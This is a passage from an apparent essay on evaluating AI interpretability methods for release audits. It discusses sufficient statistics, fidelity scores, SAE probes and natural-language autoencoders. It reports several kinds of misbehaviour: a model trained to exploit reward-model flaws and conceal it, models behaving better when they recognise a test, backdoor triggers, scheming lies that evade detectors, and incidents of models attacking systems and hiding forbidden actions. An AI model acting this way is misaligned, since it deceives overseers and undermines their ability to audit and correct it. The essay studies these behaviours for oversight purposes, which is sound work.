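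The effects on confidence were clearer. Three variants raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half, with no sign of a matching gain in accuracy. This could be dangerous in a high-stakes release decision. If releasing a defective model is 50 times as bad as holding a sound one, an auditor should hold a model with a 4% probability of a defect, but would release it if an explanation lowered their estimate to 1% without good reason.

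The variants with the best fidelity scores were not the most helpful. One common fidelity test removes features in the order an explanation ranks them and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The variant that did best on this test had the lowest rating for clarity. Another test adds the features back and measures how quickly certainty returns, and the variant that did best on it had the second-lowest clarity rating. Across individual cases, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no positive link between standard fidelity scores and either clarity or confidence. But clarity and confidence don't measure the quality of decisions, and the variants' effects on accuracy were too uncertain to establish which fidelity scores, if any, predict better decisions.

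Another approach is to design explanations around what people miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could make little use of them. One version of the explanation also highlighted the facts that gave the AI's prediction information that people's own estimates lacked. The researchers had identified these facts from an earlier group's answers.

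For the AI model that had more to add to people's estimates, the prediction alone reduced their average error by 6.5 percentage points. The reduction was 5.2 points with an ordinary Shapley explanation and 7.1 points when highlights were added to that explanation. The highlighted explanation was clearly better than the ordinary one, but its interval overlaps with the interval for the prediction alone. To build a similar explanation for audits, researchers would first have to collect auditors' unaided verdicts on models whose defects the researchers already knew.

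## Sufficiency for one decision and sufficiency for all

Explanations are usually summaries. A language model's activations on a page of text can run to millions of numbers, but an auditor may read only a paragraph about them, five features, or one score. An ideal auditor can't make better decisions from a summary than from the data it summarizes. Some summaries are as useful as the full data for one decision but much less useful for another.

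### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians have had a test for lossless summaries since Ronald Fisher's work around 1920. A summary T of data X is a sufficient statistic if, once T is known, the distribution of X no longer depends on the state. The factorisation criterion gives an easier way to check this. T is sufficient exactly when

P(x | s) = g(t(x), s) × h(x)

for every observation x and state s. The factor g may depend on the state but depends on the data only through the summary, and h does not depend on the state at all. If the data factorise in this way, P(x | t, s) is h(x) divided by the sum of h over all observations with the same summary, and the state drops out. In the other direction, one can take g to be P(t | s) and h to be P(x | t).

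For example, suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to learn its chance of heads, θ. A particular sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, which depends on the sequence only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient. Given three heads, each of the 120 possible orders has probability 1/120 whatever θ is. Similarly, an auditor who tests a model on 100 texts needs to keep only the number of rude continuations, if the results are independent. If some models turn rude only late in a long session, the count is no longer sufficient because the order also matters.

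A sufficient statistic and the full data each Blackwell-dominate the other, so they are equally valuable in every decision. The statistic is a garbling of the data because it merges outcomes. The data are also a garbling of the statistic. For example, someone who knows that ten coin flips gave three heads can shuffle three heads and seven tails to get a sequence with the same distribution as the real one, without knowing the coin's bias θ.

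By Bayes's rule, observations with the same value of a sufficient statistic lead to the same posterior. The coarsest sufficient statistic merges all observations that share a posterior, so it amounts to reporting the posterior. If the only question is whether a model is defective, the posterior probability of a defect is enough, however much data went into it. QuantEcon gives a shortcut for checking a summary when the state has two values. The summary is sufficient if a single strictly convex measure of the difference between the distributions under those two values, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is as large for the summary as for the data.

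Short sufficient statistics are unusual when the state can vary continuously, as a failure rate does. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) shows that sufficient statistics let a decision-maker compress data without loss of optimality. But it also cites the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which implies that, under regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose length stays fixed as the data grow. These families include the distributions of coin tosses and the normal distribution. Nobody has shown that the activations of language models follow a distribution from such a family.

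### Sufficiency for one decision

An auditor with one decision to make can use a weaker standard. A summary is sufficient for a decision problem if the best expected payoff is the same with the summary as with the full data. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) develops this idea for systems that predict a label from an input.

A summary meets the standard exactly when, for each of its values, some action is optimal for every full observation that it merges. To prove this, let u(a | x) be the expected payoff of action a after observation x, and let d be any rule that chooses an action from the summary. The expected payoffs with the summary and with everything are

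Σₓ P(x) u(d(t(x)) | x)  and  Σₓ P(x) maxₐ u(a | x)

Each term on the left is at most the matching term on the right, so the sums are equal only if d picks an optimal action after every observation that can occur. Such a rule exists only if merged observations share an optimal action.

If every observation has a single best action, the coarsest sufficient summary contains only that action. Any other sufficient summary must contain enough information to work out that action, and anything else in it is unnecessary for this decision.

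### Four kinds of model

Suppose a model can be sound, verbose, biased or sabotaging, and a full report identifies which. Holding the model back has a payoff of 0. Retraining reduces the payoff by 0.5 and fixes verbosity and bias, but often leaves sabotage in place.

| Kind | Share of models | Release | Retrain | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verbose | 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
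| Biased | 10% | −5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sabotaging | 5% | −50 | −20 | 0 |

If the developer can only release or hold, sorting models into two groups is enough. Release is best for sound and verbose models, and holding is best for the other two kinds. A summary that gives only the model's group has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, the same as the full report. A classically sufficient statistic would have to distinguish all four kinds.

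The two groups are no longer enough when the developer can also retrain models. The developer should now retrain biased models and hold sabotaging ones, but the summary puts both in the same group. Retraining that whole group would lose 0.95 on average across all models, so the developer should still hold it, for an expected payoff of 0.8. With the full report, the developer can expect 0.85. A summary with three groups, separating biased from sabotaging models, would also achieve 0.85.

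These three groups are right only for this cost of retraining. If the cost fell to 0.1, retraining a verbose model would be worth 0.9, while releasing it would be worth only 0.8. Verbose models would then belong in the same group as biased ones, so a summary that works at both costs would have to distinguish all four kinds of model.

At a cost of 0.2, releasing and retraining a verbose model are equally good, so a summary can group verbose models with sound ones, for which release is optimal, or with biased ones, for which retraining is optimal. This gives two coarsest summaries, with no reason to prefer either. Sevetlidis's condition allows both because it only requires merged observations to share at least one optimal action. A summary can't merge all three kinds because sound and biased models have no optimal action in common.

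Research on linear optimisation uses a stricter condition. In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (2025), a decision-maker picks the plan with the lowest total cost but knows only some measurements of the costs. The measurements are sufficient if any two lists of costs that would give the same measurements also have the same best plans. The condition must hold for all possible lists of costs, so it requires no prior, which may suit an auditor who cannot defend one. A few measurements can still be enough. For example, a driver choosing between two routes that share a motorway doesn't need to know the motorway toll. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) reports that the number of cost directions relevant to the decision is often much smaller than the number of costs.

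### Approximate sufficiency

Most real summaries will lower the best expected payoff at least slightly compared with using the full data. We can call a summary sufficient within ε if this loss is at most ε. The two-group summary is sufficient within 0.05 for the choice between releasing, retraining and holding.

When an auditor can't calculate the loss directly, a bound is available from the distance between posteriors. Let qₓ be the posterior after the full observation x, and qₜ the posterior after its summary. The distance is total variation, by the convention that includes a factor of one half:

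TV(qₓ, qₜ) = ½ Σₛ |qₓ(s) − qₜ(s)|

The total variation distance TV(qₓ, qₜ) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the posteriors qₓ and qₜ give to any set of states. Let R be the most that any one action's payoff can vary between states. An action's expected payoffs under qₓ and qₜ then differ by at most R × TV(qₓ, qₜ).

Let aₓ be the best action after observation x. An auditor with only the summary takes the best action for qₜ, which under qₜ is at least as good as aₓ. On average, the auditor therefore loses no more than the difference between the expected payoffs of aₓ under the two posteriors:

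loss ≤ R × E[TV(qₓ, qₜ)]

If the distance were defined without the factor of one half, R/2 would replace R. R can often be made smaller by adding the same amount to every action's payoff in one state, which changes no decision. For releasing or holding a model at cost ratio r, the smallest possible R is (1 + r)/2, half the sum of the two losses.

If a summary omits the result of method A, which flags 80% of defective models and 10% of sound ones, the average distance with a 10% prior is 0.17 × 0.371 + 0.83 × 0.076 = 0.126. At a cost ratio of 9, the bound on the loss is 5 × 0.126 = 0.63, which equals A's value at that ratio. At a ratio of 50, the bound is 3.2, but the actual loss is zero because A changes no decision. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can be small even when the distance is large. Unlike Le Cam's deficiency, this distance depends on the prior.

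An average loss can also hide rare disasters. In the four-model example, never retraining biased models produces an average loss of 0.05, the same as releasing one sabotaging model in every thousand models. Anyone who finds the second much worse should change the payoffs instead of lowering ε, since a smaller ε would rule out both.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

The coarsest sufficient summary can be useless to anyone with other evidence. At a cost ratio of 50, the best action after either result from A is to hold the model, so the coarsest summary is always "hold". An auditor who also gets "hold" from a second such method learns nothing, although the actual results of two methods with unrelated mistakes are together worth 0.53 at this ratio.

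It would be better to report, for each method, the factor by which its result multiplies the odds of a defect. The auditor could then combine two results by multiplying their factors, but only if the results are independent given the state. Liang gives an example where even full posteriors are not enough. Four possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely. One person learns whether the truth is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and another learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Whatever they learn, each assigns a probability of 50% to the event {1, 4}, but together they would know whether it had happened.

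A verdict is also hard to check. Suppose the cost ratio is 30 and A's operators report only whether to release. The reader thinks there is a 20% chance that A is broken and clears everything. After a recommendation to release, the probability of a defect is 4.2% instead of 2.4%. Because 4.2% is above the switching belief of 1/31, or 3.2%, the reader should hold the model. If a log showed that A was working, the reader could release the models A cleared. The verdict alone is sufficient only if the reader assumes that A works as described.

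Recommendations that are sufficient for two separate decisions can be insufficient when the decisions compete for resources. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of a defect and another has a 50% chance, and a full investigation costs 0.4 and always finds the truth. With a cost ratio of 10, holding the models without investigation would have an expected loss of 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Both are worth investigating, and if the auditor can afford both investigations, two reports that contain only the recommendation "investigate" are sufficient. If there is money for only one, the auditor should choose the first model, for a gain of 0.4 instead of 0.1, but the reports don't show which model that is. The two recommendations are sufficient when the payoffs add up and neither choice restricts the other.

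A change in stakes can also make a sufficient summary insufficient. Suppose half the models that a method clears have a 0.5% chance of a defect and half have a 4% chance. At a cost ratio of 10, the auditor should release them all, so "cleared" is a sufficient summary. At a cost ratio of 50, the auditor should release only the safer half. An auditor who can't tell the halves apart should hold every cleared model, and loses an extra 0.37 per model on average.

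Detail left out because one decision doesn't need it may be impossible to recover later. Sevetlidis trained small neural networks on data in which each input had a more likely label and one of five levels of confidence in that label. When a network learned to predict only the more likely label through a narrow layer, a probe on that layer recovered the label every time but the confidence level only 20% of the time, which is chance. With a wider layer, the probe recovered the confidence level 31% of the time, although the network didn't need it for the task.

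He found a similar pattern with photographs of plants and animals. When a network with a 64-number layer was trained to recognise only the biological family, a probe could identify the species 32% of the time. This rose to 43% with a 512-number layer, and to 54% when a network of that size was trained on species directly. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, but these results suggest that a method trained to support one decision may support a different one poorly.

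### How wide the class of decisions must be

Any way of grouping the states is sufficient for some decision. *Natural Abstraction* shows this with a decision that scores 1 for naming the right group and 0 otherwise. Even a grouping that puts sound models with sabotaging ones would be sufficient for a decision of this kind, though few people, if any, would face it. A claim that an explanation is sufficient therefore has little content unless it specifies the decisions.

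As the class of decisions grows, a summary has to keep more information. It must be classically sufficient if and only if, for every two different posteriors the data can produce, the class contains a decision in which no action is optimal under both. In that decision, a summary that merged the two posteriors would lead to a suboptimal action under at least one of them. If the class has no such decision for some pair, a summary can merge that pair, keep everything else, and still be sufficient for the whole class.

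*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) applies this condition to an agent that must store a summary of its data before learning which decision it will face. The smallest summary that always allows the best choice distinguishes two datasets exactly when they lead to different posteriors. *Natural Abstraction* adds that the stored summary may be only a label. A report that puts a model in "category 7" is no use to an auditor who doesn't know that category 7 means a 47% chance of a defect.

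When a model is either defective or sound, the choice between releasing and holding it depends on the probability that it is defective and on the cost ratio, which is the cost of releasing a defective model divided by the cost of holding a sound one. For any two different probabilities, there is a cost ratio at which one favours release and the other favours holding, so a summary that supports the best choice at every cost ratio must keep the exact probability. If the ratio is certain to be between 5 and 30, the summary can merge all probabilities above 16.7%, where holding is always best, and all those below 3.2%, where releasing is always best. It has to keep the exact probability only between those limits. If a method can produce only ten different probabilities, nine cost ratios, one for each gap between neighbouring values, are enough to require the summary to keep all ten distinct.

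With more than two states, two-action decisions are still enough to test whether a summary is sufficient for all decisions, as long as their payoffs can be anything. This is because for any two different posteriors, some two-action decision has a different best action under each. Comparing two unrelated methods is harder, and two-action decisions can miss a difference between them. Testing a summary is simpler because it is already known to be a garbling of its data.

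A single decision can also require the whole posterior. Sevetlidis notes that this happens under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true probabilities maximise the expected score. It also happens when a developer chooses how much to spend on monitoring, if the best amount always rises with the probability of a defect.

In *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024) consider a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price c that changes daily. The best amount to stock is the level that demand exceeds with probability c. If the wholesale price were always $0.30, the retailer would need to know only the 70th percentile of demand, but if it can be anything between $0 and $1, the retailer needs every percentile, which is the whole distribution.

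The summary can be much shorter if the chosen action only has to be close to the best. Gopalan and colleagues consider outcomes between 0 and 1 and losses that change no faster than the outcome does. About 1/ε numbers are enough to choose an action within ε of the best for any such loss. If the losses are also convex in the outcome, roughly 1/ε^(2/3) numbers are enough. For an ε of 0.001, that is about 100 numbers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

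*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes omnipredictors as predictors that someone can train once and then use with any loss in a broad class. An auditor who doesn't yet know the stakes would want an explanation with this property. However, learning the true probabilities is infeasible in general, so an omnipredictor guarantees only that its user will do about as well as with the best rule in some fixed set, and even that rule may be poor.

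## When reconstruction fidelity is the wrong target, and when it is not

An explanation that closely reproduces a model's activations might seem ideal for an auditor who doesn't yet know the stakes, since whatever the decision depends on ought to be somewhere in the reconstruction. The argument for ranking methods by fidelity has two premises:

1. An explanation with higher fidelity preserves more information about the model.
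2. More information never makes decisions worse.

If both premises are true, an auditor should always prefer the method with the higher score. The second premise is true for an ideal auditor if "more information" means Blackwell dominance, but not if it means more bits, as the comparison of methods A and B showed. The argument therefore holds only if the higher-scoring explanation Blackwell-dominates the other.

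One method's output sometimes contains everything in another's, as when it lists the same SAE features in the same order and then adds a few more. But independently developed methods are rarely related in this way, and ranking them by reconstruction fidelity can then put them in the wrong order.

### A rare trigger

Suppose a model does something harmful only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. One coordinate of its activation is 10 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and the phrase appears in one input in 1,000. The mean square of this coordinate is therefore 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. The other coordinates are unrelated to the phrase, average zero, and have a total mean square of 99.9. The first coordinate's mean is 0.01, so the total variance is almost exactly 100.

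A reconstruction that reproduces every other coordinate perfectly but always gives 0 for the trigger has an average squared error of 0.1, so it explains 99.9% of the variance. If a probe reads only the trigger coordinate, and its output is turned into a reconstruction by filling in zeros everywhere else, the average squared error is 99.9 and the reconstruction explains 0.1% of the variance.

A developer must decide whether to block each of the model's replies. Blocking a harmless reply incurs a loss of 1, and letting a harmful one through incurs a loss of 500. One reply in 1,000 is harmful, so without any signal the best policy is to let everything through, for an expected loss of 0.5 per input. The reconstruction looks the same with and without the phrase, so it cannot reduce this loss, and it would not help at any other ratio of the two losses either. The probe detects every case without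 false alarms and reduces the loss to zero.

The probe is also more useful than the reconstruction for a release decision. If an auditor ran the probe on 3,000 random inputs, there would be a 95% chance that at least one contained the phrase and exposed the defect. The auditor would not find the defect by using the reconstruction on the same inputs.

Weighting the coordinates equally would not fix the score. If the activation has 4,000 coordinates and researchers rescale each one to have the same variance, the trigger accounts for 1/4,000 of the total variance, and the reconstruction that drops it still scores 99.975%. Giving the trigger more weight would work, but researchers would do that only if they already suspected it mattered.

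The probe's maker knew where to look, which is an advantage over an auditor who has never heard of the trigger. But the reconstruction wouldn't help that auditor either, so this advantage doesn't make the comparison unfair.

### When a high score does protect decisions

If the reconstruction is exact, anyone who has the explanation and the decoder can recover the activation. An ideal auditor can therefore make any decision at least as well from the explanation as from the activation, but a real auditor may be unable to read the explanation.

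A limit on the worst error can also be enough. If the error in the trigger example is below 5 on every input, the reconstructed coordinate is above 5 when the phrase is present and below 5 when it is absent, so a cutoff at 5 makes no mistakes. More generally, an error limit is enough if activations that require different actions are always at least twice that limit apart.

The usual scores limit only the average error, which is a much weaker guarantee. Each input that the cutoff misclassifies adds at least 25 to the total squared error, so the share of misclassified inputs is at most the average squared error divided by 25. At 99.9% of variance explained, that limit is 0.4% of inputs, four times the share that contain the phrase. To guarantee that misclassified inputs are at most a tenth as common as the phrase, a reconstruction would have to explain at least 99.9975% of the variance, far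 more than natural-language autoencoders do.

Average error is a better guide when the payoff changes smoothly with the activation. Suppose that moving the activation by a distance e never changes any action's payoff by more than L × e. An auditor who acts on a reconstruction with error e can overestimate the chosen action by at most Le and underestimate the best one by at most Le. Averaged over inputs, this gives

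expected loss ≤ 2L × average error

where the error is a distance, not a squared distance. In the trigger example, letting a reply through has a payoff of 0 when the coordinate is 0 and −500 when it is 10, so L is at least 50. Dropping the trigger produces an average error of 0.01, and the bound is 1. The actual loss is 0.5. The bound holds, but it is too loose to be reassuring because the payoff is so sensitive to one coordinate.

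L is small in some practical problems. For example, a company might store compressed activations to save memory, where the only downside is slightly worse next-token predictions. The increase in prediction loss is then the company's payoff, up to a conversion into money, so it is correct to rank compression methods by it.

Medical images give an intermediate case. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) used three image models to reconstruct 520 close-ups of breast lesions, then gave the originals and the reconstructions to the same fixed classifiers. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. The AUC stayed within 0.005 of its original value for the two nearly lossless models, but fell by 0.253 for the third, which was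 much less faithful. For masses, one of the two kinds of lesion, it fell from 0.802 to 0.461, which is worse than guessing. The AUC for telling the two kinds of lesion apart fell less, by 0.105.

A large loss of fidelity clearly damaged the diagnoses. Small differences in fidelity were less informative, since the more faithful of the two nearly lossless models was not measurably better for detecting malignancy. Even those two models changed the classifier's prediction for 10% to 16% of lesions. The image models also received a label for each lesion, which may have helped them preserve the diagnosis.

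### Attributions that add up

Some attribution methods satisfy an exact rule instead of approximating the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. Completeness requires the weights to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline. Linearity requires the weights for a sum of models to equal the sum of the weights for each model. Two popular methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, have both properties.

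Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than guessing how a model behaves near the input. In the worst case, an auditor's detection rate is no higher than their false-alarm rate, no matter how they interpret the weights.

For example, suppose a model scores loan applicants by income alone, giving 0 at the baseline income and 1 at a certain applicant's income. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 1. That holds whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's income, so the attribution doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would improve the score. Running the model again with a slightly higher income would show this directly.

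Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task first, and point out that evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex attribution method. Their theorem concerns the worst case within a class of models, so attributions may still be informative about many models people actually train. But an auditor can't infer that an attribution is informative because its weights add up.

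### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text added to make a model comply with a harmful request, and the jailbreaks in the test differed from those in training. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

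Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the SAE discards some information about harmful intent. The result is compatible with ranking methods by fidelity, because it shows only that an imperfect reconstruction can be worse than the original. Evidence against that ranking would have to include reconstructions that score better on fidelity but are no more useful.

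In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in conditions where they might have an advantage, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar data. The SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Newer SAE designs had reduced this loss at a given level of sparsity, with no clear matching gain in their probing results.

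Another test, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), used artificial data whose true features were known. SAEs could score well on reconstruction while missing most of these features. In the paper's conference version, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. How far this applies to language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations, whose true features nobody knows.

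SAEs did help Smith and colleagues debug their data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, and SAE features revealed differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Removing these differences may have made the ordinary probes look better, since they could otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the intent. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect this kind of problem about as well. The Google DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs but kept them as a tool for exploration.

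### The case for broad understanding

In most of these tests, someone had named the task in advance. Researchers who study models broadly do not know which decisions their work will inform, so they may prefer a method that is fairly useful for many decisions to one that is very useful for only one. For example, suppose ten kinds of hidden defect are equally likely to be the one that matters next year. A probe for one kind is worth 0.8 if that defect matters and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.08. A general method that is worth 0.2 whichever defect matters is the better choice until they know which one will. The benefit of being prepared for several possible decisions is called option value.

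Breadth matters most for finding defects that nobody has thought of, which a method trained without labels might reveal. The method need not be very reliable. If it produces ten possible causes of some strange behaviour and one is correct, it may still help the auditor a great deal, as long as checking the other nine takes little effort.

An auditor can keep the model's weights and wait to build a probe until the decision is known. Waiting loses no information, because an explanation computed from the weights alone can't contain any information that the weights lack. But an auditor who finds a worrying transcript a few days before a release may not have time to collect examples, or may not know which examples to collect. A general method that is ready to use could then be worth far more than the option of building a better one.

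This is a good argument for breadth, but it supports ranking by fidelity only if fidelity measures breadth. The reconstruction in the trigger example scores 99.9% but would not help with any decision about the trigger. Whether better reconstruction usually brings broader understanding is an empirical question. The best evidence that it can do so comes from natural-language autoencoders.

### What natural-language autoencoders gained from reconstruction

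Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves of the autoencoder on summaries written by Claude, after which it explained about 30% to 40% of the variance. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction, which raised that figure to between 60% and 80%. Although they did not reward descriptions for being true or useful, results on the five tests with known answers also improved. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 version's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing versions of the autoencoder than for deciding whether anyone needs one.

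The descriptions also helped researchers find a problem in the training data that would have been hard to anticipate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples.

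Another use was to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it, since such a model may behave better in the test than in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The figures moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations. But nobody can observe what the model believed, and a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thought a test was 20% likely.

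An audit of a planted behaviour gave a clearer result. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented research on 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

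With the autoencoder, agents could find this cause without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of a flawed reward model that connected them.

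The autoencoder's advantage depended on what else the auditor had. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented research, often found it almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder added nothing. It also did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model flaws, while those from layers two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the quirks but not their common cause. Some later auditing tests found no uplift.

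Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe can run on every token, so an auditor looking for a specific defect might do better to use a probe and describe only the few passages it flags.

### Fidelity in training and fidelity as a ranking

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* uses reconstruction as the training target because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so descriptions can't be checked directly. Instead, a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This works for training if descriptions keep improving with reconstruction until training ends. Ranking methods by reconstruction has to meet a harder condition, because the scores must put finished methods, which may have very different designs,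 in order of their value to an auditor.

Even in training, fidelity alone was not enough. In some early experiments without the initial training on summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while variance explained went up. The two language models were apparently passing information in a form people could not read. Starting from readable summaries solved this, and training also penalised descriptions for drifting too far from the model's initial writing style. With these restrictions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced fidelity only slightly, so their ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

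Versions with equal fidelity scores can differ greatly in readability. In an informal trial, a simpler form of the reward produced substantially clearer writing at the same variance explained, although training was slower and results on one of the other tests were slightly worse. Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictions lowered the fidelity score, though many auditors would prefer the rewritten version. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so an auditor can't take a rising score as a sign that individual claims are becoming more reliable.

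Fidelity remains useful for some comparisons. If a new version of an autoencoder scores much lower than the last one on the same model and layer, something has probably gone wrong. Early in training, when all the tests improve together, researchers can also track fidelity instead of running every test at each step. Fidelity is much weaker evidence for choosing between an autoencoder and a probe, or between two late versions of the same autoencoder. It is weaker still if a developer has trained an explainer to score well while leaving out one incriminating fact.

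### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now thinks it would have progressed much faster by measuring success on practical tasks. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but the team could not tell what a lower, nonzero error meant for anything it wanted to do.

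The team now begins with a goal, which it calls a North Star, that would help make advanced AI safe. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should indicate progress towards that goal. One example is finding a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers may also explore without a task, ideally for about two weeks at a time, but should then find a task to test what they have learned.

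Neel Nanda, who leads the team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, in large part because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A result like this could change a release decision. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

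A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If 95% of the lies in a benchmark contain an admission but only 5% of a scheming model's lies do, the detection rate will fall from 95% on the benchmark to 5% on the scheming model. The team recommends checking regularly for ways the task and the goal might diverge, and replacing the task if they do. This is sensible, but a divergence may be hard to notice when the goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

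Proxy tasks share a weakness with fidelity scores, since both are measurable substitutes for something else. But unlike variance explained, a proxy task specifies what the auditor must find out and what counts as a right answer. Someone facing a real decision can therefore compare the decision's states, payoffs and prior with the task's, and design another task if they differ.

Other critics worry that the programme would discourage curiosity-driven work. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to work that way, but it thinks such work is already too common relative to its value because many researchers enjoy it most. The two sides disagree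 about how to divide effort, and neither has measured the returns to each kind of work.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that researchers who use a model's internals must do extra work and still compete with black-box methods that avoid it. He expects the surviving projects to be those that improve a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. He thinks natural-language autoencoders may eventually fail on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given claim, and the language model writing the description may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

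Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which are serious for anyone who wants to know how a model computes its answers. But a signal can be useful without being traceable. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the descriptions contained false claims but still helped agents find a cause that the researchers already knew to be correct. Traceability matters more when nobody knows the answer, as with a release decision, because the auditor then has fewer ways to tell a real finding from an invented one.

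Some researchers with more ambitious aims also reject reconstruction as the target. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in single neurons, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own parts without first training an SAE to approximate them, but they would still need to determine which facts about the network are relevant to a given decision.

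Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading models' written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was considering when it acted. Lindsey reports that tools that turn activations into text already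 support some of the monitors Anthropic uses, but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

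## Audits of developers with interests of their own

A company that examines its own models usually wants to find their defects. An outside auditor may face a developer who wants to release the model whatever the audit finds, and who can change the model before the auditor sees it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a conflict of this kind between a lender and a financial regulator. The lender builds a model that scores loan applicants. The regulator may want smaller gaps between racial groups than the lender does, or more caution about a recession. It can't examine the whole model, because the model is too complex or the lender keeps it secret, so it has to rely on a simple description.

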